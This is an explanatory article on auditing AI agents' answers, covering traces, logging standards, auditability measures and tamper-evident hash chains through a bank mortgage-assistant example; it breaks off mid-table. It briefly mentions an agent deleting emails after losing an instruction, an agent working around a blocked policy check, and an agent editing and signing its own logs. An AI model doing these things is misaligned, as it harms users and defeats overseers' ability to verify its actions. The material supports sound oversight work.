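# Auditing the accuracy of AI agents' answers when their production cannot be traced

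## Why can an operator often not say how an AI agent produced an answer?

A language model is a program that continues a text by computing which words are likely to come next. An AI agent is a system that uses such a model in a series of steps. Before it answers, it can search documents, query a database or call other software, and the result of each step is added to the text that the model continues. Banks and hospitals have begun to give customers and staff access to such systems. The organisation that deploys an agent, its operator, is responsible for what the agent tells people but often does not own the model. Instead, it rents access from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and sends each request to the provider's servers.

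One answer therefore depends on components that different organisations control and change on their own schedules. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines traceability as the ability to work out afterwards which components, settings and decisions led to a system's behaviour at a given moment. To do this, an operator needs both a trace, which is the linked record of the steps of one run, and an audit trail, which is a protected chronological record that links traces to versions, settings, approvals and the people responsible.

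Ojewale and colleagues describe the case of a retail bank whose assistant answers mortgage questions while human loan officers keep the authority to lend. The bank further trains a provider's proprietary model on old customer-service transcripts and its own mortgage policies. Its engineers write prompt templates, choose settings for the length and variety of the answers, and connect the model to the product catalogue. Months later, a loan officer passes on a complaint. A customer followed the assistant's guidance, and underwriters then found the recommended mortgage unsuitable for that customer's income and risk. To investigate, the bank must know which version of the model was serving that channel at the time, which templates and settings were active, who had approved them, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations, this information is scattered across experiment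 trackers, software release logs, configuration files and email threads.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a customer of this bank has £200,000 outstanding on a fixed-rate mortgage and asks how much she may repay this year without a charge. The assistant, which can search the bank's policy documents and look up account balances, replies that she may repay £20,000.

The bank's software first assembles a text for the model. This text starts with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the customer never sees, followed by the conversation so far and the new question. If an employee has since overwritten the template with an edited version, nobody can recover the text the model worked from. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text, so agent software compacts older material in long conversations, and an instruction can be lost. *LMLineage* (2026) describes a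 publicly reported incident in which an assistant with access to a mailbox deleted business emails after compaction had removed the instruction not to delete, and there was no objective way to establish what else had been lost.

The software then sends the text to the provider with a model name, which may be an alias, a label that the provider can point at a newer model. Google points its "latest" aliases at each new release of a given model variation and promises two weeks' notice by email. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that all nine providers it compared offered versioned identifiers, but only two published a central list of the exact version behind each alias. DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions since May 2024. If the bank logged only such an alias, its log does not identify the model.

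A fixed model identifier removes only some of the uncertainty about what produced an answer. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) stay constant for the lifetime of an identifier. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change, and occasionally the observable behaviour changes slightly too. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this drift from the replacement of one model with another, because the provider regards a drifting model as the same throughout.

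Outsiders have tried to measure how often such changes happen. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers queried 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve models, every hour for more than four months. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to a single next word-piece in adjacent windows of 24 readings, and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of the suspected changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, so the result is weaker evidence about proprietary models like the bank's.

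In a smaller study of models that companies rent, *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had four models decide in September 2025 how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn a third from the access route used for the audit. The fourth still ran under its old name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the premium it gave them had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Facchini measured bias, not accuracy, but a bank has little reason to assume that a model's mortgage answers have stayed the same when the model has changed in another respect under the same name.

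Providers can take weeks to notice a fault. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded its models' answers in August and early September 2025, and acknowledges that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. A similar episode affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in 2026. LeadDev reports that the company lowered the agent's default reasoning effort on March 4, and Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quotes the company's account of a bug, shipped on March 26, that kept clearing earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for an hour. The models had not changed, so a daily record of the exact model version would not have revealed the problem.

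Chance also affects the answer. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word-piece, and the serving software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely word-pieces, and can change an answer's content as well as its wording. The bank can log only the settings it knows about, and *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that even honest providers choose temperatures, cut-offs, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that the same version of the model may no longer be available when somebody tries to repeat the run.

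Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they act. For the customer's question, that text might state that the answer requires the early-repayment rule and the current balance. The bank cannot read it. OpenAI does not return reasoning text through its programming interface, and the operator also cannot read the reasoning carried over from one turn to the next. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting gives access to the raw reasoning. An operator can request a summary written by a different model, but recent models return no reasoning text by default. Both companies can return an encrypted copy for use in later requests, so a bank may have the complete reasoning behind an answer in its archive but be unable to read it.

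The model now requests a document search, which returns a passage from the bank's policy allowing customers to repay ten per cent of the balance each year free of charge. In most organisations, the search index changes as staff add, correct and withdraw documents. If the bank lowers the limit to five per cent a month later and replaces the document, an investigator who repeats the search will find the new rule and may wrongly conclude that the assistant misread the policy. To check whether it did, the investigator needs a stored copy of the passage, or of the index as it was at the time of the original search.

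Once it has the rule, the assistant calls the account system for the balance. A log of this call can still be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that contains an agent's database call but omits the query and the data returned. An investigator at the bank would learn from such an entry that the assistant had looked up a balance, but not whose balance it was or how much.

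Suppose further that the account system did not respond at first, and the software retried and got a day-old figure from a backup copy. If the log lists only the successful call, the run looks normal. Nian and colleagues find that retries, fallbacks and approvals are among the parts of a run that existing tools most often omit. In their example, an agent drafts an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the text, and a human approves the second version. If the record omits the blocked attempt, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied from the start or found a way around the rule.

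Finally, the assistant multiplies £200,000 by ten per cent and gives its answer. A loan officer copies it into an email to the customer. The email contains the figure and the officer's name, but no run number, model version or time of the search. Nian and colleagues regard this as normal in business. They say that people routinely copy agents' output into reports, emails and ticketing systems that strip the technical data, and that when several companies run parts of one system, each may hold only a fragment of the trace.

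### Accuracy, traceability and explanation

When the customer complains, people at the bank are likely to ask "how did it come up with that?" They could be asking whether £20,000 is correct (accuracy), which steps preceded the answer (traceability), or why the model wrote these words rather than others (explanation). Answering one of these questions need not help with the others. Four versions of the mortgage case show how accuracy and traceability can vary independently.

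| Record of the run | Answer given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | £20,000, right | The search returned the current policy, the look-up returned the right balance, and the arithmetic is sound. |
| Complete | £20,000, wrong | The bank had already lowered the limit to five per cent, but the index still held the old policy. The right figure is £10,000. |
| None | £20,000, right | Only the email survives. A loan officer checks the policy and the balance for that day and arrives at the same sum. |
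| None | £30,000, wrong | Only the email survives. The same check gives £20,000. The officer cannot tell whether an old policy, a wrong balance or bad arithmetic lay behind the error. |

In the case of the outdated index, the bank can reconstruct every step, and the answer follows faithfully from the document that the search supplied. The answer is grounded, meaning that a source supports it, but it is still false. Checking the accuracy of the untraced answers requires records to compare them with, here the policy and the balance on the relevant day. A bank keeps these records for its ordinary business, whether or not it has an AI agent. Without a trace, however, the officer cannot identify the cause of an error, and so cannot use that cause to find other customers who received the same wrong figure for the same reason.

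*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of work on agents' records, argues that correct final answers are not enough to make an agent trustworthy, because an operator also needs to know which evidence supports them and where in the run a failure began. This argument supports keeping traces in addition to checking answers, but it does not show that a trace is evidence of a correct answer.

An explanation is harder to obtain than either. Ojewale and colleagues state that an audit trail establishes the order of events but does not show that one event caused another. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent looking for a computer fault. In one run, it checks the listener, the component that accepts database connections, because it plans to go through every layer from the top down. In another, it checks the listener because it noticed the letters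 "TNS" in an error message. The log shows the same step in both runs. Likewise, the mortgage assistant could have taken its ten per cent from the retrieved policy or from an old transcript in its training data, and the trace would look the same. Asking the model does not reliably solve the problem. In an experiment in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), about half of the passages that a model named as the source of its answer did not lead to that answer when the model received them alone.

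### Missing records and opaque models

An operator may be unable to say how an answer arose for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is that the operator has no record of a fact that existed at the time and could have been stored. Examples are the text of the system prompt, the retrieved passage, the failed first call to the account system and the model version behind an alias. Engineers can capture most of these. Nian and colleagues built software that intercepted each tool call before it ran and wrote a signed record of it. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible beside the seconds a model takes to respond. But the provider holds some of the missing facts, and for those the bank depends on what the provider agrees to disclose.

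A bank that starts keeping traces today also cannot use them to explain the answers it gave last month, since later analysis cannot restore a field that no system captured. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* argues that an agent's reasons for its steps, too, generally cannot be rebuilt faithfully from the saved state of a finished run. The model may never have stated its intention, or may have stated one that it produced after the fact.

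The opacity of the model is a separate problem, and more logging does not solve it. If the bank had stored every input and output, and the provider had preserved the weights, settings and random draws, an engineer could repeat the calculation and obtain the same sentence about £20,000. But the calculation would consist of billions of arithmetical operations on learned numbers, none of them labelled "early-repayment rule". The engineer still could not say, in terms that a customer or a court could use, what made the model write that figure. *LMLineage* frames the operator's unanswered question as which input sentences caused which output sentences. The raw inputs and outputs do not contain the answer, so somebody must infer it from them.

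Operators sometimes say they cannot account for an answer because models are opaque. In the mortgage complaint, opacity would explain very little of this difficulty. Three ordinary facts about the software would be enough to explain most of the ways the figure could have gone wrong: which policy the search returned, how old the balance was and whether the first look-up failed.

### Auditing, auditability and accountability

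Nian and colleagues distinguish between auditing, auditability and accountability. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what the agent did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility, using whatever evidence is available. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that process to succeed. The goal is accountability, which an operator achieves when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and who or what was responsible for any violation. They conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which follows almost by definition from their sense of accountability. In a looser sense, a bank can still be held to account without any trace, for example by being made to compensate a customer who relied on a wrong figure.

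Their framework also precisely defines "we cannot tell". An auditor who applies a rule to a record can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record lacks the information needed to decide. For example, a rule might allow the assistant to quote a repayment sum only from a balance less than an hour old. If the log does not include the balance's age, the rule is undecidable for every answer the assistant has given, and adding more entries of the same design would not help.

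The method covers only rules that a program can check mechanically, such as whether an approval came before an action. The original complaint was about whether a mortgage suited a customer's income and risk, which is a matter of judgement that the record alone cannot settle. An agent can also follow the rules and still give a wrong answer. The assistant with the outdated index could have followed every procedural rule the bank had written, left a complete and trustworthy record, and told the customer that she could repay twice the permitted amount.

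## What must be recorded for an answer to be reconstructed?

To reconstruct the mortgage assistant's £20,000 answer, an investigator needs a record of each step and a way to tell which steps belong to the same run. Engineers who monitor large software systems already use a format that provides both. It records each step, such as a database call, as a span with a name, a start time, an end time, its own identifier, the identifier of the step that started it, and other fields describing what happened. All the spans of one run share a trace identifier, so software can collect them and display the run as a tree.

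The tree for the mortgage question has the whole run at the top and six steps below it: a model call that requests a document search, the search, a second model call that requests the balance, two attempts at the balance look-up, and a third model call that writes the answer. The table below gives invented entries for this run. Its last column shows how the April 2026 text of *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* treated each field. The text comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for monitoring data.

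| Field | Entry for the mortgage answer | Status in the conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation identifier | C-1182, 12 May, 14:02 | Required when available |
| Model requested | "bank-mortgage" | Required when available |
| Model that answered | "bank-mortgage-april-18" | Recommended |
| Prompt template | Number 15 | No field for the number; the text of the instructions is opt-in |
| Settings | Temperature 0.2, at most 800 word-pieces | Recommended |
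| Search query | "early repayment limit fixed rate" | Opt-in |
| Document found | MP-07, relevance score 0.91 | Opt-in |
| Document version | Version 3 | Not among the suggested properties |
| Tool arguments | Account 4471, current balance | Opt-in |
| First look-up | Timed out | Error type required if a step fails |
| Second look-up | £200,000 from the backup copy, one day old | Opt-in |
| Approval | Loan officer sends the figure at 14:20 | No field |
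| Answer | "You may repay £20,000 this year" | Opt-in |

"Opt-in" means that monitoring software should leave the field out unless the operator switches it on. Under the conventions, tools should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because this text is often large and sensitive. A bank that installed standard tools and kept the default settings might learn that a particular model took nine seconds to answer on 12 May, but it would not have the question, the passage, the balance or the answer.

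An operator that wants the text can record it in the spans, but the conventions describe this as suitable mainly for testing. For live systems with sensitive data, they recommend storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference in the span. As of April, the conventions did not yet define a common way to write those references.

All the fields specific to generative AI had the status "Development", so their names and meanings could still change. The project has since moved them to a separate repository, according to its notice *Moved*. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, dates the move to June 2026 and found no official release there by 21 August. The span for document searches was added only in version 1.40 of the conventions, according to the database company Greptime (2026). Tools written for version 1.36 or earlier should keep producing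 the old format until someone switches them. A bank's traces can therefore follow a published standard and still contain no search step in the standard form.

Support for the format is spreading. Anthropic's platform began exporting such traces in October as a public beta, according to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026). But someone still has to connect each agent framework to the conventions, test the connection and maintain it as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this as substantial engineering work for every new framework, and reports a trial in which AI agents do much of it and engineers review their work.

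### Five dimensions of auditability

A bank needs more than a list of fields to judge whether its record is good enough. Nian and colleagues start from what an auditor's verdict must contain, which they write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). The action under review is s, its context is c, the finding of compliance or violation is ν, the component or chain of people and components responsible is r, and the guarantee that protects the record against alteration is σ. Each element depends on a different property of the record. These five properties are the dimensions for assessing the record, and each has two measures.

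| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record; share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record shows; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can settle; delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
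| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of relevant actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average number of links recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can the record be trusted? | Strength of protection, on a four-level scale from none to digital signatures; time needed to verify the whole record |

Suppose the bank considers four steps of the mortgage run relevant: the search, the two balance look-ups and the loan officer's approval. Its log contains only the search and the successful look-up, so its coverage is 2/4, or 50 per cent. If an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct each step, and the log has three for the search and two for the look-up, its fidelity is (3/4 + 2/4)/2, or 62.5 per cent. The two measures can differ widely, since a log with every tool's name but no arguments or results has perfect coverage and a fidelity close to zero.

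Counting phases has a similar weakness, because a record that shows nine phases out of ten may lack one step or a thousand. The second lifecycle measure therefore adds up the missing steps or the missing time. With either measure, an auditor still can't determine whether a phase missing from the log took place. If the bank's log shows no approval, nobody may have approved the answer, or the software may have failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase, but treat the problem as unsolved.

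The paper formally defines a run as auditable if seven of the ten measures reach thresholds chosen for that deployment. The other three (detection delay, average chain length and verification time) describe the quality of an audit and have no threshold. The paper gives no empirical guidance on setting the thresholds and no formal proof that five dimensions are enough. A bank can use the framework to find gaps in its logs, but calling its assistant "auditable" would mean little unless it also disclosed its thresholds.

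### What one missing field can do

Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable from the record if any field needed to decide it is missing from every step that could help. This is because an auditor can decide the rule only if the fields recovered from those steps, taken together, include every field the rule requires.

Suppose the bank has a rule that the assistant may quote a repayment limit only from the policy in force on the day of the answer. To check compliance, an auditor needs the document's identifier, its version and the date of the answer, and can then use the bank's policy register to find out when that version was in force. The trace shows document MP-07, version 3, on 12 May. If the register shows that version 4 replaced it on 1 May, the assistant broke the rule.

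Without the document's version, the trace still shows that the search returned MP-07 with a score of 0.91, but it would show the same for either version. The £20,000 points to the old ten per cent limit, but does not prove that the assistant took that limit from the retrieved document. The bank also cannot check any other rule that depends on the version, such as a ban on withdrawn documents or a requirement that policy changes reach customers within a day. If three of the bank's twelve rules need the version, the share of rules it can check falls from 100 to 75 per cent.

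A bank could follow OpenTelemetry's conventions and still have this gap, because they suggest only an identifier and a relevance score as the minimum for each retrieved document, even when an operator switches on the field for these documents. The bank can close the gap by giving each version its own identifier, or by logging every change to the search index so that an auditor can work out the version from the time of the search. If it stores the full text sent to the model, the auditor can compare the passage with archived copies of the policy, although this fails if the passage is the same in two versions.

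The proposition also needs a careful reading when a rule has several conditions. Suppose a rule requires both a current policy and a balance less than an hour old. A day-old balance proves a violation, whichever version of the policy the agent used. An auditor needs the policy version only to show that an answer complied, so an incomplete record can sometimes prove a violation even when it could not prove compliance.

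### Who approved the version, and when

A perfect trace of the run on 12 May would show that the assistant used prompt template 15, but not whether anyone at the bank had agreed to the change from template 14. The lifecycle records proposed by Ojewale and colleagues are meant to supply this information. They begin when the operator chooses a base model, and record its exact version, how the bank obtained it, its licence terms, its intended and excluded uses, and who is responsible for it in production. Later entries cover training data, test results, release, changes to live settings, incidents and repairs.

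People also record three kinds of decision alongside these technical events. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset, a model version or a wider release. A risk waiver permits a departure from normal controls, within a stated scope or until a stated date. An attestation is a statement that something is true, for example that testing was complete. Each entry records the decision's owner, the reason, the model or deployment concerned, any conditions and the supporting documents. All events share a few fields, including a time, an actor and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Cryptographic links make later changes detectable.

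For the mortgage assistant, such a ledger might show that the model risk committee approved the April model for website customers on 18 April, and that the model went live on 22 April. On 29 April the head of digital channels signed a waiver allowing the search index to be updated monthly instead of nightly until the end of July. On 6 May an engineer replaced template 14 with template 15, with no approval recorded afterwards.

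If the policy changed on 1 May, the waiver explains why the assistant was still reading version 3 eleven days later, which nothing in the trace could have explained. But the ledger does not show which document the search returned for this customer, or that the first balance look-up timed out. An investigator needs both records, and they must share identifiers. If the trace omits the template number, nobody can connect the missing approval to the customer's answer.

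Nian and colleagues criticise the scheme for tracking the life of a model but leaving out the tool calls, retries and handovers that make up an agent's run. The scheme does include events for requests to a live model and the model's responses. In the small open-source library that Ojewale and colleagues wrote to demonstrate the idea, these events record the response time, fingerprints of the request and response, and optionally a short preview. A fingerprint could confirm that the text in a loan officer's email is what the assistant produced, but nobody could rebuild the answer from it.

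Ojewale and colleagues also return to their example of a mortgage complaint and conclude that the ledger would show which versions, settings and approvals applied, but the bank would still have to study its logs and interview staff to learn why the customer received unsuitable advice. The library shows that developers can add such records with little code. The paper leaves it to future field studies to determine whether organisations would maintain the records or use them well.

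### What the code around the model must record

Tool logs also omit changes to the text the model works from. Suppose the customer had mentioned early in a long conversation that she had already repaid £5,000 this year, leaving an allowance of £15,000. If the software later compacts the conversation and drops her remark, the assistant will answer £20,000. The search, the look-up and the arithmetic will all appear correct in the trace, and nothing in the final prompt will show that her remark was dropped.

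Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, identify eight transfers of information and specify what an agent's harness should record at each. The harness, their term for all the code that runs between model calls, moves information among four stores: the text the model currently sees, the full history of the session, the agent's long-term memory and the outside systems on which the agent acts. A transfer can let in unchecked content, lose something in rewriting, or restore an earlier state incompletely.

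| Transfer | What happens | What the harness should record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A document or tool result enters the model's text | Its source, trust and sensitivity labels, a fingerprint of the content, and the call that produced it |
| Context assembly | The harness loads instructions, tool descriptions and memories | A fingerprint of each, and the decisions to admit memories |
| Compaction | The harness shortens a long conversation | Identifiers and user instructions kept or dropped, and a pointer to the full transcript |
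| Memory write | The agent stores something for later sessions | The source passages, the writer, and the result of any verification |
| Consolidation | The harness merges stored memories | The sources of each merged entry, how much authority they had, and which entries it replaces |
| Action | The agent acts on an outside system | The tool, its arguments and their origin, the approval used and how often, and the time |
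| Rollback | The harness undoes earlier steps | The states it restored, any matching state on the model's server, and effects it could not undo |
| Delegation | The agent gives a task to another agent | The task, the permissions passed on, and the result returned |

The harness writes these records because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. In the case of the £5,000 repayment, an investigator could use the compaction record to find the original transcript, which still contains the remark.

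Studies that Shah and Kathrotia cite suggest that such losses are common. On one test suite, compaction methods kept an average of only 17 per cent of the constraints that users had set. In another study, a harness undid some steps but the model's server kept its internal working data from them. This data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases. The discarded text was no longer in the request, so even a complete copy of the prompt would not have revealed the cause. A bank that rents its model usually cannot see this server data, and could record only that it was hidden.

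To test their scheme, Shah and Kathrotia carried out 240 multi-step agent runs and planted faults in half of them. Records modelled on OpenTelemetry's spans exposed 23.3 per cent of the faults and raised false alarms in 35 per cent of the runs without faults. A log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7 per cent and the full transfer records exposed 98.3 per cent, neither with any false alarms. Removing the fields that link each piece of text to its sources roughly halved the share of faults that could be traced to the exact step. The experiment provides little evidence of how often such faults occur in deployed systems, because the planted faults were of the kinds the records were designed to catch. It shows, however, that software that checks an ordinary trace can miss most of them.

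### What is known about existing agents

Nian and colleagues tried to gauge how far public agent software is from being auditable. They scanned six well-known open-source projects, including the programming agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, using a tool built by members of their group that reads a program's code without running it. The scanner reported 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. Tool functions that don't check what the model sends them accounted for 64 per cent of the findings.

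Nian and colleagues infer from these findings that the systems would be hard to audit. They reason that a system that does not validate tool inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions, and that projects that neglect basic security are unlikely to meet the stricter demands of an audit. That is plausible, but an agent with poor security can still log every call in full, and good security does not guarantee any logging. The scan did not measure what any of the six systems recorded while running, and Nian and colleagues call the result proxy evidence. The scan also covered no commercial products, where the problem would affect banks most.

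The count of findings is uncertain because many may be false positives. A later version of the tool produced 680 raw findings when run on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and automated sorting dismissed 615 of them as likely false positives. In the six-project scan, 134 of the 617 findings fell into the highest confidence tier.

Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which researchers replayed logs of existing agent runs through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The program caught most chains of attack, but it also flagged 29.3 per cent of harmless runs because it could not tell approved actions from unapproved ones.

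### Cost, and how to choose

Storing the records themselves costs fairly little, which partly answers the objection that logging everything would be expensive and produce records nobody could read. In Shah and Kathrotia's test, an average record took 524 bytes, and writing one typically took between 12 and 82 millionths of a second. If a mortgage answer involves ten transfers, a million answers a day produce about five gigabytes of records. The full prompts and documents take up more space, and some checks, such as whether a summary has preserved a customer's instructions, need an extra model call each time.

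Privacy is a harder problem because mortgage conversations contain people's incomes and debts. Ojewale and colleagues advise operators to prefer descriptive data over raw text, redact what they keep, and log who consults it. Nian and colleagues list similar measures, including encryption, but concede that they have not established which leave enough detail for an audit. The records can also be hard to read because a busy system can generate millions of them, and Ojewale and colleagues accept that nobody can use them without software that filters and summarises them and flags anomalies.

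Nian and colleagues argue that operators should design the evidence around the rules it must support. Operators can apply this by listing the questions an auditor will have to answer, identifying the fields needed to answer each one, and recording those fields. For the mortgage assistant, an auditor needs the document version to check whether the policy was current, the balance's timestamp to check whether the balance was fresh, and the template number and a matching approval to check whether anyone had authorised the instructions. OpenTelemetry's counts of word-pieces served from a provider's cache help engineers control costs, but an auditor cannot use them to answer any of these questions.

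The method works only for questions that somebody thought of in advance. In April, the bank might not have thought to ask whether compaction was dropping customers' earlier repayments, and a record designed without that question in mind would not contain the answer. Keeping the full text for a limited time, in a restricted store that the smaller records link to, gives some protection. Auditors can then work from the selected fields and open the full text only when those fields don't answer a question.

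Such a store must also cover every run. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces, which is enough to notice that answers are getting slower but may not include the particular answer someone complains about. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the mechanism that sends text to separate storage should work even for runs left out of the sample.

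## How can an auditor trust the record, and what if it is missing?

Suppose the bank's trace shows that the assistant read version 3 of the repayment policy eleven days after version 4 replaced it. The entry is awkward for the bank because it shows that the wrong answer came from the bank's out-of-date search index. If an employee changed "version 3" to "version 4", the trace would suggest that the model had misread a current policy. The edited entry would look like any other in an ordinary database table. Tamper-evident logging lets an auditor detect such a change, though it doesn't prevent it.

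### A hash chain with three entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody can in practice find two texts that share one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces fingerprints of 64 characters. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

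hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function and hᵢ is the new fingerprint. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software starts from a fixed value, h₀. The library by Ojewale and colleagues uses the word "GENESIS" for this value. The table shows a log of three entries, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint once entry 1 has changed |
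|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search returned MP-07, version 3 | 4f1a | b853 |
| 2 | Look-up returned £200,000, one day old | c07d | 1e60 |
| 3 | Assistant answered £20,000 | 92be | 7a39 |

An auditor checks the log by starting from h₀ and recalculating each fingerprint. If the employee has changed entry 1 to "version 4", the calculation gives b853 where the log has 4f1a, and the check fails. If the employee also overwrites 4f1a with b853, entry 1 passes, but entry 2 now gives 1e60 instead of c07d. To hide the change, the employee must recalculate every later fingerprint too. A computer can do this quickly, and the resulting chain is internally consistent. The auditor will notice only by knowing from another source that the last fingerprint used to be 92be, but that one short string is enough to check every entry before it.

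Crosby and Wallach (2009) already called this design "classic" in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, which introduced a more efficient way to check a log. To prove that an entry belongs to a hash chain, the log's owner must supply everything between that entry and a fingerprint the auditor trusts, which could take 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events.

Their alternative, the history tree, combines the fingerprints of entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one fingerprint remains at the top. To prove that an entry is present, the owner supplies the entry and the fingerprint of the neighbouring branch at each level, and the auditor recalculates the top fingerprint. Doubling the log adds one level, so the proof for 80 million events takes about three kilobytes. If the bank writes ten records for each of a million answers a day, a day's tree has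 24 levels, and an auditor can check one customer's entry without receiving anyone else's. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains yesterday's entries unchanged.

### Signatures and outside time-stamps

A digital signature makes it harder to rewrite the whole chain. The recorder signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The employee could recalculate the fingerprints but could not sign them without the private key. However, the signature does little to reassure a customer who distrusts the bank itself, since the bank can sign a rewritten log with its own key.

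For an outside time-stamp, the bank sends its latest fingerprint to an independent service, which adds the time and signs both. Crosby and Wallach describe a version in which the log's owner regularly publishes a fingerprint somewhere public, such as a newspaper. If the bank publishes one at midnight on 12 May, it can still alter the entry from 14:02 during the ten hours before midnight, but any later change to that entry would contradict the published value.

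Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, treat the length of this interval as an engineering choice. The more often the owner expects an attacker to take over the logging machine, the more often that machine should report to a trusted one. A bank worried about changes within minutes of a complaint would need to send out fingerprints every few minutes. It must also start before the dispute because, as Nian and colleagues point out, signing an existing log cannot show that nobody altered it beforehand.

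*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing the fingerprints of agents' records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy. This would supplement ordinary logging, which would still have to store the records' contents. A single bank could use a time-stamping service or an external auditor instead, provided the bank could not alter the copy.

### What an intact chain leaves open

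If the employee deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still match their fingerprints, and nothing in the log shows that a third existed. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, reports a short test of this kind. The software caught forged signatures and changes to an entry's time, model or tool, but missed deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Replaying a chain confirms that nobody has truncated it, as Ojewale and colleagues state, but only if the auditor knows the latest fingerprint or the expected length.

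The auditor must also get that information from somewhere the log's owner cannot change. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), memory software for agents, keeps the chain's length and latest fingerprint in a separate file. This reveals a deletion made only in the main database, but someone who controls the computer can alter both. *Governed MCP* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls inside the operating system, guarantees its chain only between restarts, so an intact chain from the current session doesn't show that logs from earlier sessions are complete.

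A chain also cannot reveal events that were never recorded. If the software logged only the successful balance look-up and not the earlier timeout, the shorter log would pass every check. Numbering the entries exposes a gap when someone deletes one, but it leaves no gap for an event the recorder missed, because that event was never assigned a number.

The chain also doesn't make an entry true. If the backup system returned the wrong balance, the log will preserve that balance with a valid signature and an accurate timestamp. Schneier and Kelsey make the same point about attacks. Their methods protect only the entries made before an attacker takes control of the logging machine, because the attacker can then make it write anything.

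An operator could also keep two logs, each with a valid chain, and show one to its internal auditors and the other to a regulator. Crosby and Wallach therefore require auditors to compare the fingerprints they receive, or the operator to publish a single series of fingerprints for everyone. They add that somebody must carry out the checks, because an operator that knows nobody will examine a particular fingerprint can alter the entries that depend on it.

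### Who should run the recorder and hold the keys

An agent that can run commands or write files may be able to edit a log on its own computer, and a fault or instructions in a malicious document could lead it to do so. If the signing key is also on that computer, the agent can sign the edited log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) avoids this by putting the recorder and the authorisation rules on a separate machine and giving the agent no keys. The recorder calculates its fingerprints from digests of the data, so an operator can later erase a customer's details without breaking the chain.

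Schneier and Kelsey designed a safeguard for machines that cannot immediately send every log entry elsewhere. The logging machine and a trusted machine start with the same secret key. After each entry, the logging machine replaces the key with a fingerprint of it and destroys the old key. An attacker who takes over after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501, but cannot calculate the earlier keys needed to forge the first 500 entries. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can calculate all the later ones and check the log. The attacker can still delete old entries, but the trusted machine will detect this when the two machines next communicate.

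Who holds the signing key and the fingerprints should depend on whom the record has to convince. To guard against a dishonest engineer, the bank can give the signing key to a security team that doesn't run the assistant. A customer in dispute with the bank needs someone outside the bank to hold the fingerprints. Crosby and Wallach designed for this harder case, in which the log's owner writes and signs every entry but nobody trusts the owner. In their scheme, whoever submits an entry gets the new fingerprint back and immediately passes it to the auditors. A bank could do something similar by including the current fingerprint with each answer it sends.

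### Four levels of integrity, and a test of the cost

Nian and colleagues grade evidence integrity, the last of their five dimensions, on four levels. The last column of the table below shows how each level applies to the mortgage log.

| Level | Protection | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | No means of detecting a change | An employee replaces "version 3" with "version 4" |
| 1, append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries | No cryptographic link binds the entries, so the auditor has to trust the storage system |
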